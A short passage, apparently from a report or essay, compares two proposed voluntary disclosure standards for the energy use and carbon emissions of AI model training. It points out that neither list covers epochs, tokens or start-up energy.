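Bashir and colleagues propose a minimum that developers could voluntarily report now, covering the final run's full electricity use, the local grid's average carbon intensity and an estimate for hardware. Raza and colleagues would add the type and number of chips, the running time and the base model. Neither list includes the number of epochs or tokens, or the energy used at start-up, so readers could not calculate what an extra epoch emits even if a developer reported everything on both lists.
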